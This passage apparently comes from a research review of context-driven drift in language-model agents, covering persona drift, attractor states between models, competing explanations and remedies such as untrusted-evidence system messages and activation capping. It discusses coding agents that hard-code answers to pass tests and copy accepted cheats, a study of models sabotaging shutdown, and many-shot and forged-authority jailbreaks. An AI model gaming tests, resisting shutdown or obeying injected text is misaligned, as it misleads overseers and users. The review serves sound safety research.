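Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, come closer to separating the effect of the latest message from that of the history. They collected 57 real sessions in which people had worked with coding agents. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for a typical assistant's reply, such as one that disclaims personal preferences. The gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

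The latest message is identical in both conditions, so any gap must come from the history. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. The table shows when the gap appeared in four Claude models. Its margins of error are wide, about 0.4 either way for all but Opus 4.1.

| Agent steps in the context | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
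| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

History clearly matters in three of these models, but its length makes little difference after the first few dozen steps. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. It also remained after software condensed the history to save space. Sessions with shuffled content and sessions from unrelated projects produced gaps of about the same size. The models seem to respond to the kind of conversation they are in, which a short stretch of text can reveal.

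This fits poorly with prediction 1, that models follow conduct more the more often they see it. It fits better with a norm that depends on the situation, much as a person can tell within a minute whether a meeting is formal. The session does show a way of speaking, since most of the 23 models were continuing a transcript that a Claude model had written. A model that is shown an agent chatting informally with a colleague may treat that as how the assistant talks here.

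The size of the effect is uncertain. Over the 57 sessions, the main judge, itself a Claude model, gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165. The averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and their combined estimate was only 0.037. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted most. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so some newer models still drift. Drift is not necessarily harmful. A model that names Python as its favourite language has departed from its usual manner but has not misled anyone about anything important.

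Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near their default character. This seems to contradict these results, but the two teams measured different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis, its internal position recovered but its answers did not. They intervened at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had needed several for activation capping. Still, a model's position on the axis evidently doesn't fully predict how it will speak.

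Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, also found that drift levels off, using three small or older open models that mostly played customers with a goal. They measured how far each model's predictions for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and history. If D is this difference, they modelled its change from one turn to the next as

change in D = a + b · D

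When b is negative, D tends to return to a fixed level, −a/b, which was 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. But b is also negative if D only fluctuates randomly around a constant, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. Two different models' next-token predictions also differ from the start. The results are therefore good evidence against runaway drift within about ten turns, but weak evidence that anything pulls a drifting model back.

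### Where conversations between models end up

Conversations between models have no human to change the subject, so they might show what happens when a displayed manner can build on itself without interruption. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted every reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies fell in a different region from every other model's. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states that physical systems settle into. The regions remained when neither copy had a side to defend.

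When two different models debated, each usually moved towards the other. Let s be where model A ends up with a copy of itself, p where its partner ends up with a copy of *itself*, and m where A ends up when it debates that partner. The pull on A is

α = (m − s) · (p − s) / |p − s|²

An α of 0 means A did not move towards its partner, and an α of 1 means it moved all the way to it. The average α was 0.266 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the two models' separate endpoints. The models also moved considerably in other directions, so they did not simply move towards each other.

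The partners picked up habits during the debates. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and models that debated it began to do so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. Opinions did not follow this pattern. Some models softened their assigned positions, GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, and Grok kept an extreme position throughout.

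If a model follows descriptive norms, it should take on its partner's habits, and this is some of the clearest evidence of that in long conversations. But there must be another reason why one debater influenced the other more, since neither had higher standing or more allies. Claude Haiku may have stronger habits from training, which would be a more extreme prior in the Bayesian account by Bigelow and colleagues.

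The best-known attractor is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. In about 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, philosophical discussion gave way to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near-silence. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen looked for this state in 60-message conversations between copies of seven models (*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed in it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

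Ko and Geiping mention one possible mechanism, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. The two speakers would then be creating a norm by imitating each other. But imitation alone doesn't determine where they end up. Copies of Grok also had only each other to imitate, and they did not become mystical, so the outcome must depend largely on each model's training. In the debates, models without an assigned side did not grow steadily more extreme in their opinions, so any such amplification doesn't extend to everything a model expresses.

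Lopez-Sola and colleagues put the finished conversations into the models' context and then asked harmful questions about subjects such as chemistry and biology. The share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve, although Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests. The gains were larger after conversations that ended in bliss, but those conversations and the others came mostly from different models. A dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the gains.

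### Which kinds of drift fit?

Norms best explain drift when a model picks up its partner's manner, as Li and colleagues' chatbots and Ko and Geiping's debaters did. They also help explain why a model stops hedging when a user objects to the hedging. They add little to the explanation when a model merely loses an assigned character, since the instruction's weakening influence can explain that, or when two copies of a model settle into a state peculiar to their training. The drift in therapy-like conversations seems to be mainly a response to what the user has just said.

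The coding sessions rule out the simplest forms of two explanations. The model can't be reacting only to the latest message, because its responses to identical questions differed. Nor can the cause be norms that grow stronger with every turn, since the gap was present after 25 steps and then stayed the same. Even the most favourable cases don't distinguish norms from copying, because the partner behaved in a certain way without any sign that the behaviour was approved or disapproved of. To tell the two apart, a debater could keep commenting on the conversation while apologising for the habit. If its partner picked up the habit just as quickly, copying would be the better explanation.

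## Are models following norms, or does something simpler explain the results?

A coding agent that hard-codes a ninth answer after eight hard-coded ones may be following a norm, staying in character, completing a pattern or treating the examples as implicit instructions. All four explanations predict this behavior. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the examples, for instance by making them meaningless, marking them as rejected or attributing them to someone else.

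### Four explanations

According to the norm account, models learned to respond to norms from human writing, which is full of people who copy their neighbours and heed disapproval. Vaid argues that models reproduce patterns of human judgement found in text and that developers then train them to produce work that human evaluators prefer, so they should respond to a group's approval much as people do. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), including Cialdini, explain models' responses to classic persuasion techniques in the same way. They call these responses "parahuman" because they require no subjective experience.

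According to the character account, a model infers which character is speaking and continues as that character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author. The model learned to write many characters by predicting text, and post-training refined one of them, the Assistant. Before post-training was common, researchers could make a rudimentary assistant just by putting fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant into a model's context.

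Marks and colleagues explain broad misalignment in these terms. Someone who slips insecure code into a program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model portray a more malicious Assistant. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad misalignment does not appear. The argument is mainly about training, but examples in the context can shift the same internal representations of character traits. Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian formula expresses a similar idea.

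According to the instruction account, models treat examples as unstated requests. Developers put sample answers into prompts because they want similar answers, and post-training rewards models for working out what people want. Okamoto and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their purchasing assistant's behaviour, in which training teaches a model both to respect laws and social norms and to serve its user, and a cue in the prompt can shift the balance towards serving the user.

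The copying account says that models simply complete patterns, using circuits that researchers have partly identified.

### How copying circuits work

If a text mentions Michael Jordan and later repeats the name Michael, a model should predict "Jordan" next, not "Jackson". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this example to explain the induction head, an attention head that completes repeated sequences with help from an earlier layer. A head in that layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Jordan" also contains information about "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, the induction head attends to the position containing that information and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including nonsense.

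To find induction heads, researchers give a model a string of random tokens twice. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much of a head's attention falls on the token that came next in the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance.

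*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads were the main source of in-context learning. The evidence for this is good in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves sharply, and that removing them from a small model impairs in-context learning. But other parts of a model matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that switching off the top induction head in a 70-million-parameter model lowered a measure of in-context copying by 1.41, while switching off the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, lowered it by 2.16.

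Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate. To identify the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

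Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters on prompts containing ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads did little harm, and in models with more than a billion parameters it was no worse than disabling heads at random. Earlier work had reached a different conclusion mainly because it instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, and none changed in the opposite direction, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that simple copying helps models learn the more abstract mechanism.

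Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some attention heads copy single tokens and others copy whole words or concepts. Models need the token-copying heads to repeat nonsense. Without those heads, they paraphrase meaningful text that they would otherwise repeat exactly. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue a pattern of abstract variables, such as "the third item matches the first", whatever the items are.

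Copying can explain Vaid's first experiment only if it includes this broader kind, because every agent that cheated wrote original code. If those agents were copying, they copied the idea of fitting the code to the test. But a circuit that can copy "do what passes the test" is close to one that infers an instruction or a character trait. A model that followed norms would also need circuits to read the examples, so finding them doesn't by itself show that a model only completes patterns. None of the circuit studies involved misconduct, approval or disapproval.

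### Where the predictions differ

The table gives each account's prediction in its plainest form.

| Change to the examples | Norms | Character | Copying | Implicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are meaningless | No conduct to follow, so little change | The speaker seems to be malfunctioning, so more nonsense | More nonsense | No request to follow, so little change |
| They carry a "rejected" label | Much less imitation | Little less, if the speaker carried on after each rejection | As much imitation as before | Much less imitation |
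| They come from another speaker | At least as much influence as the model's own conduct | Less influence than the model's own conduct | The same influence if the text is the same | Influence depends on the speaker's authority |
| An unrelated question follows | Conduct loses influence, approval keeps it | The character shows in every answer | Little effect beyond format | Little effect, unless the examples imply a general manner |
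| Only one of them breaks the rule | Possibly fewer violations | Slightly more violations | Slightly more violations | Little change, since most examples ask for good conduct |

Meaningless examples help separate these explanations because they contain no norm or instruction to follow, but a model could still copy them or infer a character from them. The fund simulation by Arike and colleagues gave only weak evidence that random characters in the record increase drift. A better test would compare one repeated random string with random strings that never repeat. An induction head needs an earlier match to copy from, so only the repeated string should make it produce more nonsense, whereas a model could infer a malfunctioning speaker from either kind.

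Models should imitate a behavior less when it is rejected if they are following norms or implicit instructions, but not if they are only copying. Vaid's "rejected" label did reduce imitation, which counts against copying alone. But most agents still imitated the cheat, so approval can't fully explain the results either.

Changing who the speaker is should best distinguish the accounts, since each predicts a different result, but the findings conflict. Vaid's agents gave slightly more weight to a teammate's cheating than to their own, as the norm account predicts. Half of La Cava and Tagarelli's models gave more weight to their own character's past, as the character account predicts. Grok likewise gave more weight to the assistant's history than to a tool's in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

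The character account best explains why bad financial advice changed Gemini's answers about loneliness, but it explains fine-tuning less well. Li and colleagues changed the format of harmful training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code. Broad misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%, even though giving dangerous advice in code shows no better character than giving it in prose. They also found a direction in one model's internal activity that was linked to misalignment, and removing it from a model trained on different data made that model more misaligned. These results concern changes to the weights, and nobody has run the same tests on examples in the context.

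Showing a model a single violation is the least useful test. Only the norm account allows this to reduce later violations. No experiment on models has found such a reduction, but replications with people haven't found it reliably either.

The right explanation may also vary between models. Okamoto and colleagues compared twelve models with three theories of why people obey rules: they fear penalties, they respect the authority behind the rule, or they take the rule as a signal of what is socially appropriate. Each theory explained some of the results. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, and developers' descriptions of their training did not predict how often a model would comply. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, some obeyed only when it was worded as a command, and others obeyed only when doing so made financial sense.

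### The missing motive

People have reasons to care about approval that a model seems to lack. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reviews theories of why breaking a norm is bad for the person who breaks it. Social role theory emphasises the expectations that come with a person's position, and self-discrepancy theory the discomfort of falling short of one's ideal self. A coding agent has no reputation to protect after its session ends, and no teammate can shame or exclude it for long. Without such a motive, a model might treat a "rejected" label only as information. Vaid's results on warnings give some support to this, since a neutral note that the test was faulty reduced cheating about as much as a teammate's criticism did.

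Defenders of the norm account can reply that training produces the behaviour without the motive. In human writing, people who are rebuked often stop what they were doing, and human raters reward models for being agreeable. A model trained on both would tend to stop when rebuked, even if the rebuke had no consequences for it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* gives this reply some support. In its fruit vote, GPT-5.1 conformed more when the prompt mentioned a performance review, although no review was going to take place.

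The reply makes the norm account harder to distinguish from the character account. If a model changes its behavior after a rebuke because people in its training text did, it could equally be portraying a character who cares about rebukes. This reading fits the view of Marks and colleagues, who are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to a language model but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as a reader does with a character in a novel. The two accounts still differ on whose past conduct matters, because a norm comes from what others do, while the best evidence of a character is what that character has done.

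### Recognising the experiment

Models' training data includes descriptions of the classic psychology experiments and their results, so a model that conforms in one might have recognised it and acted as the original participants did. An August 2026 preprint examined this problem using several of these experiments, including Solomon Asch's on conformity. Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the accomplices about a third of the time.

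The preprint varies the prompt and the task material independently. The prompt either names the experiment or presents the task as routine, and the material is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure, such as strings of symbols instead of lines. An effect that appears only when the prompt names the experiment is not a general tendency to conform, and if the effect disappears with invented material, the model probably recalled it from training.

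With the routine prompt, three open models conformed in less than 1% of trials. When the prompt named Asch's experiment, two Llama models still did not conform, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B did so in 83% of trials with lines and 39% with symbols. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it gave the correct answer first and then overrode it. Llama 3.3 70B conformed only when the prompt also described it as someone who valued group harmony. It then conformed in 46% of trials with lines and 4% with symbols, and this difference looks like recall of the famous version, which used lines.

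Memorised results cannot explain everything. In another experiment, people choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. gpt-oss-120B showed this effect only when the prompt named the experiment, and the effect was larger in an invented scenario than in the textbook one. The model may have learned what such experiments are supposed to show, or it may have taken the name as a hint about how to behave, which would fit the instruction account. Giving the experiment the wrong name could help separate these explanations, but the preprint does not report such a test. Its results also come from a single model, except those for the Asch experiment.

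This problem affects some of the evidence on norms more than the rest. The fruit vote resembles a textbook conformity experiment, so recognition could have inflated its results. Vaid's programming tasks look nothing like littering or matching lines, but they come from ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark for cheating, and a model might realise that someone is testing its honesty. That realisation should make it cheat less, so it probably doesn't explain why agents so readily copied an accepted cheat. Okamoto and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by placing their assistant in a realistic workplace chat.

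### What would justify a human-like explanation?

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of human-like misalignment claim more than their evidence supports. They focus on concepts such as deception and self-preservation, but the argument also applies to norms. A model can produce the same behaviour because it is following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, repeating a habit that training rewarded or pursuing a genuine goal. One study, for example, reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

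Gupta and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has consequences that matter for safety. Causal evidence explains why the behaviour occurs, and requires interventions that rule out other explanations. The cause can be a feature of the prompt or something inside the model.

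By this standard, Vaid has causal evidence that an "accepted" label increases copying, because only the label changed. The evidence that agents copied *because* their group approved is weaker, since they could have taken the label as permission from whoever ran the system. Vaid's internal probe for permission also needs more checking. Gupta and colleagues tested two deception probes and found that they often flagged harmless sarcasm or a translation of someone else's deceptive line. A permission probe might similarly react to any talk of accepted work.

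They also found that measurements of broad misalignment depend heavily on the scoring. The misalignment rate for the same replies ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge scored them and how the researchers treated borderline scores. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. Any unusual training data may therefore cause some broad misalignment, without the model adopting a malicious character.

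One objection is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues answer that preliminary findings can justify monitoring and other precautions, but researchers should not describe those findings as settled. Another objection is that words such as "deception" are useful shorthand. Gupta and colleagues agree, provided that researchers define the word in each study in terms of something they can observe.

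The simpler explanations must meet the same demands. That an agent copied a pattern or obeyed an implicit instruction is also a claim about causes, and the studies of induction heads did not test such claims on conduct. Until an experiment separates the four accounts, a careful researcher would report only that agents cheated more after a cheat had been accepted.

### An experiment on the ninth task

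The coding agent's ninth task, with its ban on hard-coding and its sound test, offers a way to separate the four accounts. The experiment would keep the code of the eight earlier tricks the same and vary three things:

- The tricks come either from the agent itself or from eight teammates, one each.
- After each trick, a reviewer marks it "accepted" or "rejected". The test runner reports a pass in both cases, so the label doesn't suggest that the trick failed the test.
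- The system prompt either says nothing about the record or says that it is an archive, and that neither the submissions nor their labels are guidance for new work. The ban on hard-coding stays in both versions.

These variations produce eight conditions, and a ninth condition with an empty record would show how often the agent hard-codes without examples. The table shows how hard-coding on the ninth task should change under each account.

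| Account | Teammates' tricks instead of the agent's own | "Rejected" instead of "accepted" | Archive sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Stays the same or rises | Falls sharply | Barely changes |
| Character | Falls sharply | Barely changes when the tricks are the agent's own | Barely changes |
| Copying | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Implicit instructions | Barely changes | Falls sharply | Falls to the level with an empty record |

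The character account predicts that rejection will help little, because an agent that hard-codes again after seven rejections looks stubborn. The archive sentence separates the effect of norms from the effect of instructions. It removes any implied request to imitate the record, but norms can influence behavior without a request, just as a littered floor influences people even when nobody asks them to litter.

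Vaid similarly told agents that the record described what teammates had done and was for information only. With this note, 80% of GPT-4.1 agents still cheated, compared with 86% without it. That counts against the instruction account, but those agents had no honest way to pass the faulty test, so they had a reason to cheat whatever the note said.

Researchers would have to commit to the predictions in advance, because each account can be adjusted to fit a surprising result. A defender of the character account could say afterwards that a sensible agent learns from rejection. With 200 runs per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about ten percentage points, as long as the runs used many different sets of tasks. The experiment should include several models and use new tasks that they can't recognise from a benchmark. If rejection halved the rate of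 hard-coding but the other half persisted in every condition, approval and copying would each explain part of the agent's conduct.

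## Which interventions does each view recommend, and which have been tested?

When a developer finds eight hard-coded answers in an agent's record, the best response depends on why the agent would write another. Each explanation suggests changing something different.

| Suspected cause | What to change | Remedy for the ninth task |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct on display | The record | Delete the eight tricks or replace them with honest solutions |
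| Too little visible disapproval | The signs of approval | Repeat the ban just before the task and mark each trick "rejected" |
| Continuation framing | The presentation | Hand over the eight submissions as an archive to consult |
| An inferred character | The model's character | Hold the agent close to its usual character |
| Fading attention to the rule | The weight of the system prompt | Make the model attend more to the ban |

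Researchers have tested remedies of all five kinds, but on different models and different kinds of bad behaviour, so a bigger improvement in one study doesn't mean its remedy is better.

### Cleaning the record

If displayed conduct drives behaviour, the obvious remedy is to remove that conduct from the conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared removal with repairs that leave the conduct in place. The bad behaviour it studied was adopting a user's wrong answer, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent that breaks a rule.

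In each conversation, a user asked a multiple-choice question, argued for one particular wrong answer with growing insistence, and then tried to undo the damage. Shnaidman measured how strongly the model still favoured that answer:

gap = P(wrong answer after the repair) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

Seven open models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, each answered two sets of 500 questions, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A repair succeeded in a combination only if the gap was at most 0.025 in either direction and four other measures, including accuracy, also returned almost to their clean values.

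| Repair | How much of the argument stays in the context | Successes out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the argument | All of it | 2 |
| The user admits to having been wrong | All of it | 2 |
| A system message warns about the user's earlier messages | All of it | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | All of it | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | Part | 11 |
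| A rebuilt statement of the task replaces the conversation | Part | 12 |
| The conversation starts afresh, or loses every turn of the argument | None | 14 |

The result in the last row was almost certain in advance, because the standard of comparison is a conversation without the argument. It is more informative that the verbal repairs failed, although the strict criteria count some partial successes as failures. On one question set, the argument raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of choosing the wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.93, and asking the model to ignore the argument lowered it to 0.11. On the other set, the same request left the probability at 0.34, compared with 0.08 in a conversation without the argument.

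Removing only part of the argument also worked poorly. In five combinations where the argument had a strong lasting effect, the average gap was 0.46 with the full argument in the context, 0.41 without its most insistent turn, and still 0.28 with only the mildest turns left. A developer who deletes the five most blatant tricks from the coding agent's record may achieve less than expected.

The user's admission of error is the repair closest to visible disapproval, because the user withdraws their endorsement of the wrong answer. It worked no better than simply asking the model to ignore the argument. But the conversation also contained the model's own wrong answers, and Shnaidman could not tell whether the models were deferring to the user or staying consistent with themselves. Exposure to the wrong answer explains only part of the effect. Contexts that mentioned the wrong answer without a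 user arguing for it left gaps of 0.05 to 0.17, compared with 0.30 after the argument.

When Shnaidman added a block of trusted evidence about the question, without deleting anything, accuracy rose from 37% to 93%, and models chose the user's wrong answer on 4% of questions, down from 41%. The evidence came from the answer key, which a developer rarely has, but the result still suggests that correct information can outweigh a bad record where a request to disregard the record can't. Tian and colleagues found something similar when they labelled each item in a queue with its status.

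Long runs of harmful examples call for a filter, because the attacker who wrote them will not remove them. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that a short enough context would prevent the attack entirely but also deprive other users of long inputs. They had more success with methods that classify prompts and modify them before the model receives them. One such method cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, a far bigger drop than they got from placing refusals before the harmful examples. Anthropic was still studying how much these filters reduced the model's usefulness. A filter that reacts to long runs of examples could easily interfere with a user who has supplied 200 good ones.

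Developers can add examples of good conduct to a conversation instead of removing the bad conduct. The effect depends on the model and on where the examples appear, so developers who try this should put the good examples last and test the model they are using.

An agent that starts fresh partway through a long task loses the user's requirements and everything it has learned from its mistakes. Summaries preserve some of this but can distort it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated rewriting can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. Summaries may also preserve more than the developer intends. In the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, the model's unusual manner persisted after software condensed the history. Deleting turns from a context doesn't delete their results, so the eight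 hard-coded functions would still be in the project's files, where the agent could read them.

### Repeating the rule

If approval can offset conduct, the developer should make disapproval more visible at the moment the agent acts. Stronger wording of the goal reduced drift in the fund simulation, and "rejected" labels reduced the copying of cheats. Reminders apply the same idea with less effort. Prediction 2 implies they should work, because repeating a rule that has dropped out of focus should restore its influence.

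Dongre and colleagues tested reminders on their simulated customers by restating the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns. The difference between each model's predictions and GPT-4.1's fell by up to 30%, and an AI judge's scores for keeping to the goal rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, the level at which drift settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6. Drift sometimes resumed a few turns after the reminder, so a developer would have to keep repeating it.

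These gains are modest, and the first measure may exaggerate them, since two models that have just read the same sentence will tend to predict similar words. The judge's scores are better evidence. Neither measure can show that focus caused the gains, because a reminder is also a new instruction, and almost every account predicts that models follow new instructions.

A reminder on a fixed schedule can also arrive too late. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies similar problems with two common safeguards. A plan at the start of a task doesn't ensure that the agent follows it, and a check at the end may catch a departure only after hours of wasted work. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to train a second agent to detect and correct the first agent's drift during the task. This is difficult because each step towards the wrong goal can look reasonable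 by itself. The second agent's interventions are like the specific reproach in the littering experiments, rather than the general notice. This approach requires running a second model throughout the task, and each false alarm interrupts the work.

The human evidence is also a reason to be careful about what a reminder mentions. The signs in the Petrified Forest may have made theft seem normal. "Agents on this project keep hard-coding their answers, so stop" has the same flaw, because it presents the forbidden conduct as the descriptive norm. "Solutions must work for inputs outside the test" gives the rule without mentioning that other agents break it. Nobody seems to have compared two such reminders on a model. The closest result comes from Okamoto and colleagues, whose purchasing assistants complied somewhat less after a remark that most companies ignored the regulation.

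Repeating the rule takes up space. If the software inserts a 100-token rule before each of 200 messages, the reminders occupy 20,000 tokens.

### Marking material as evidence

If framing determines whether a model copies bad conduct, the conduct can stay in the conversation as long as the model treats it as information. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a block of harmful advice with a demand to continue in the same manner. One version stated the demand plainly, and the other added a forged claim of authority, headed as a system override. Within each version, the user's message was identical, character for character, and the only difference was whether a system message marked the block as untrusted evidence.

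| Attack | Subject | Misaligned replies without the system message | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct demand | Finance | 53.3% | 0% |
| Direct demand | Sports | 49.5% | 0% |
| Forged authority | Finance | 40.0% | 0% |
| Forged authority | Sports | 56.2% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 105 replies to questions on other subjects, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Human raters found no misalignment in the protected replies they sampled, and judged 14 of 16 unprotected ones misaligned. A second system message, which referred to tags around the untrusted text, also reduced misalignment from between 13% and 50% to zero in all four cases.

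Few measures in this field work so completely, but the test was easy in some respects. The system message described the block as evidence and also had higher authority than the attacker, so a model that simply obeys the highest-ranking instruction would have produced the same results. Liu and colleagues also used fixed attacks on one model. They did not test attacks that develop over several turns, and an attacker who knew the wording of the system message could look for a way around it.

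One test checked whether Gemini could still use information in the untrusted text when the system message was protecting it. Gemini had to find a verification code that appeared only in that text, while an attacker tried to make it report a false one. It succeeded in all 64 attempts with the system message, but without the message, one attack reduced the successes to 15. The protected model could therefore still use a fact from the text.

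The largest drawback of this approach is probably that it may interfere with learning from examples. Three sample solutions in a developer's prompt are useful because the model carries on in the same way. If the developer marks them as evidence, the model may stop picking up their format, their level of detail and the project's conventions. The verification code did not test any of this. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping data and behaviour apart, which would mean using the demonstration format only for conduct that the developer has checked and wants repeated, and marking everything else as material to consult. They also warn against merging tool results and assistant messages into one text, since some models, such as Grok, use the difference between them. They present the system message as a supplement to screening content and limiting what an agent's tools can do.

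Developers can protect information about who said what in a more basic way, by keeping users from typing the special markers that software uses to separate speakers. An attacker who can type these markers into a message can forge turns that look like the assistant's own. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, removed the markers from the user's text, so the attacker had to use imitations such as the word "Assistant" in brackets. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 bad examples from four collections, and for three of the collections this change alone stopped the bad replies. Prediction 5 would lead us to expect this result, since the examples kept the same words and only the evidence about their source changed. Removing the markers takes almost no effort, but it can't help when the bad turns really are the assistant's.

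### Anchoring the character

On the character account, the model behaves badly because the context has persuaded it to play someone else. The remedy is then to hold it near its default character, whatever the context contains. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the model's internal activity while it writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer, and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the model is at 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the model has drifted to 6, the smaller of −4 and 0 is −4, so the formula adds 4 times v, which returns the model to 10. Capping therefore leaves ordinary replies unchanged.

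Lu and colleagues set the limit, τ, at the 25th percentile of the positions of 912,000 replies that the models had given as themselves or in other roles. This was close to the default assistant's average position. Capping a single layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

They then gave the models 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful character with a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a replayed conversation with a lonely user, Qwen no longer promised to be the user's companion forever, and instead gently suggested contact with other people.

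Prompts like these had succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time, so even after a 60% reduction, between a quarter and a third of them would still produce harmful responses. Lu and colleagues also tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best, which probably overstates the benefit. They tested only open models without step-by-step reasoning. Developers would also have to build capping into the software that runs a model, which users of a closed model cannot do.

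The four tests also don't measure fiction writing or role-play, the abilities that capping seems most likely to damage. Requests for a distinctive literary voice are among the messages that move a model away from its default character, so a capped model might write duller fiction or play a role less convincingly.

Training can stabilise a model's character without any intervention at the time of use. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that it trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Neither kind of document demonstrated the tested behaviour, yet both improved alignment, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The result fits the character account well and resembles the finding that people's internalised norms predict their behaviour better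 than either kind of visible norm. A model that behaves better in ordinary tests may still follow examples of bad conduct in a conversation, as Claude 2.0 did when there were enough of them.

### Adding attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues attributed drift in their paired chatbots to the system prompt's shrinking share of attention, and designed split-softmax to restore it. At each attention head, the method replaces the system prompt's share π with a larger one:

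new share = π^k, with k between 0 and 1

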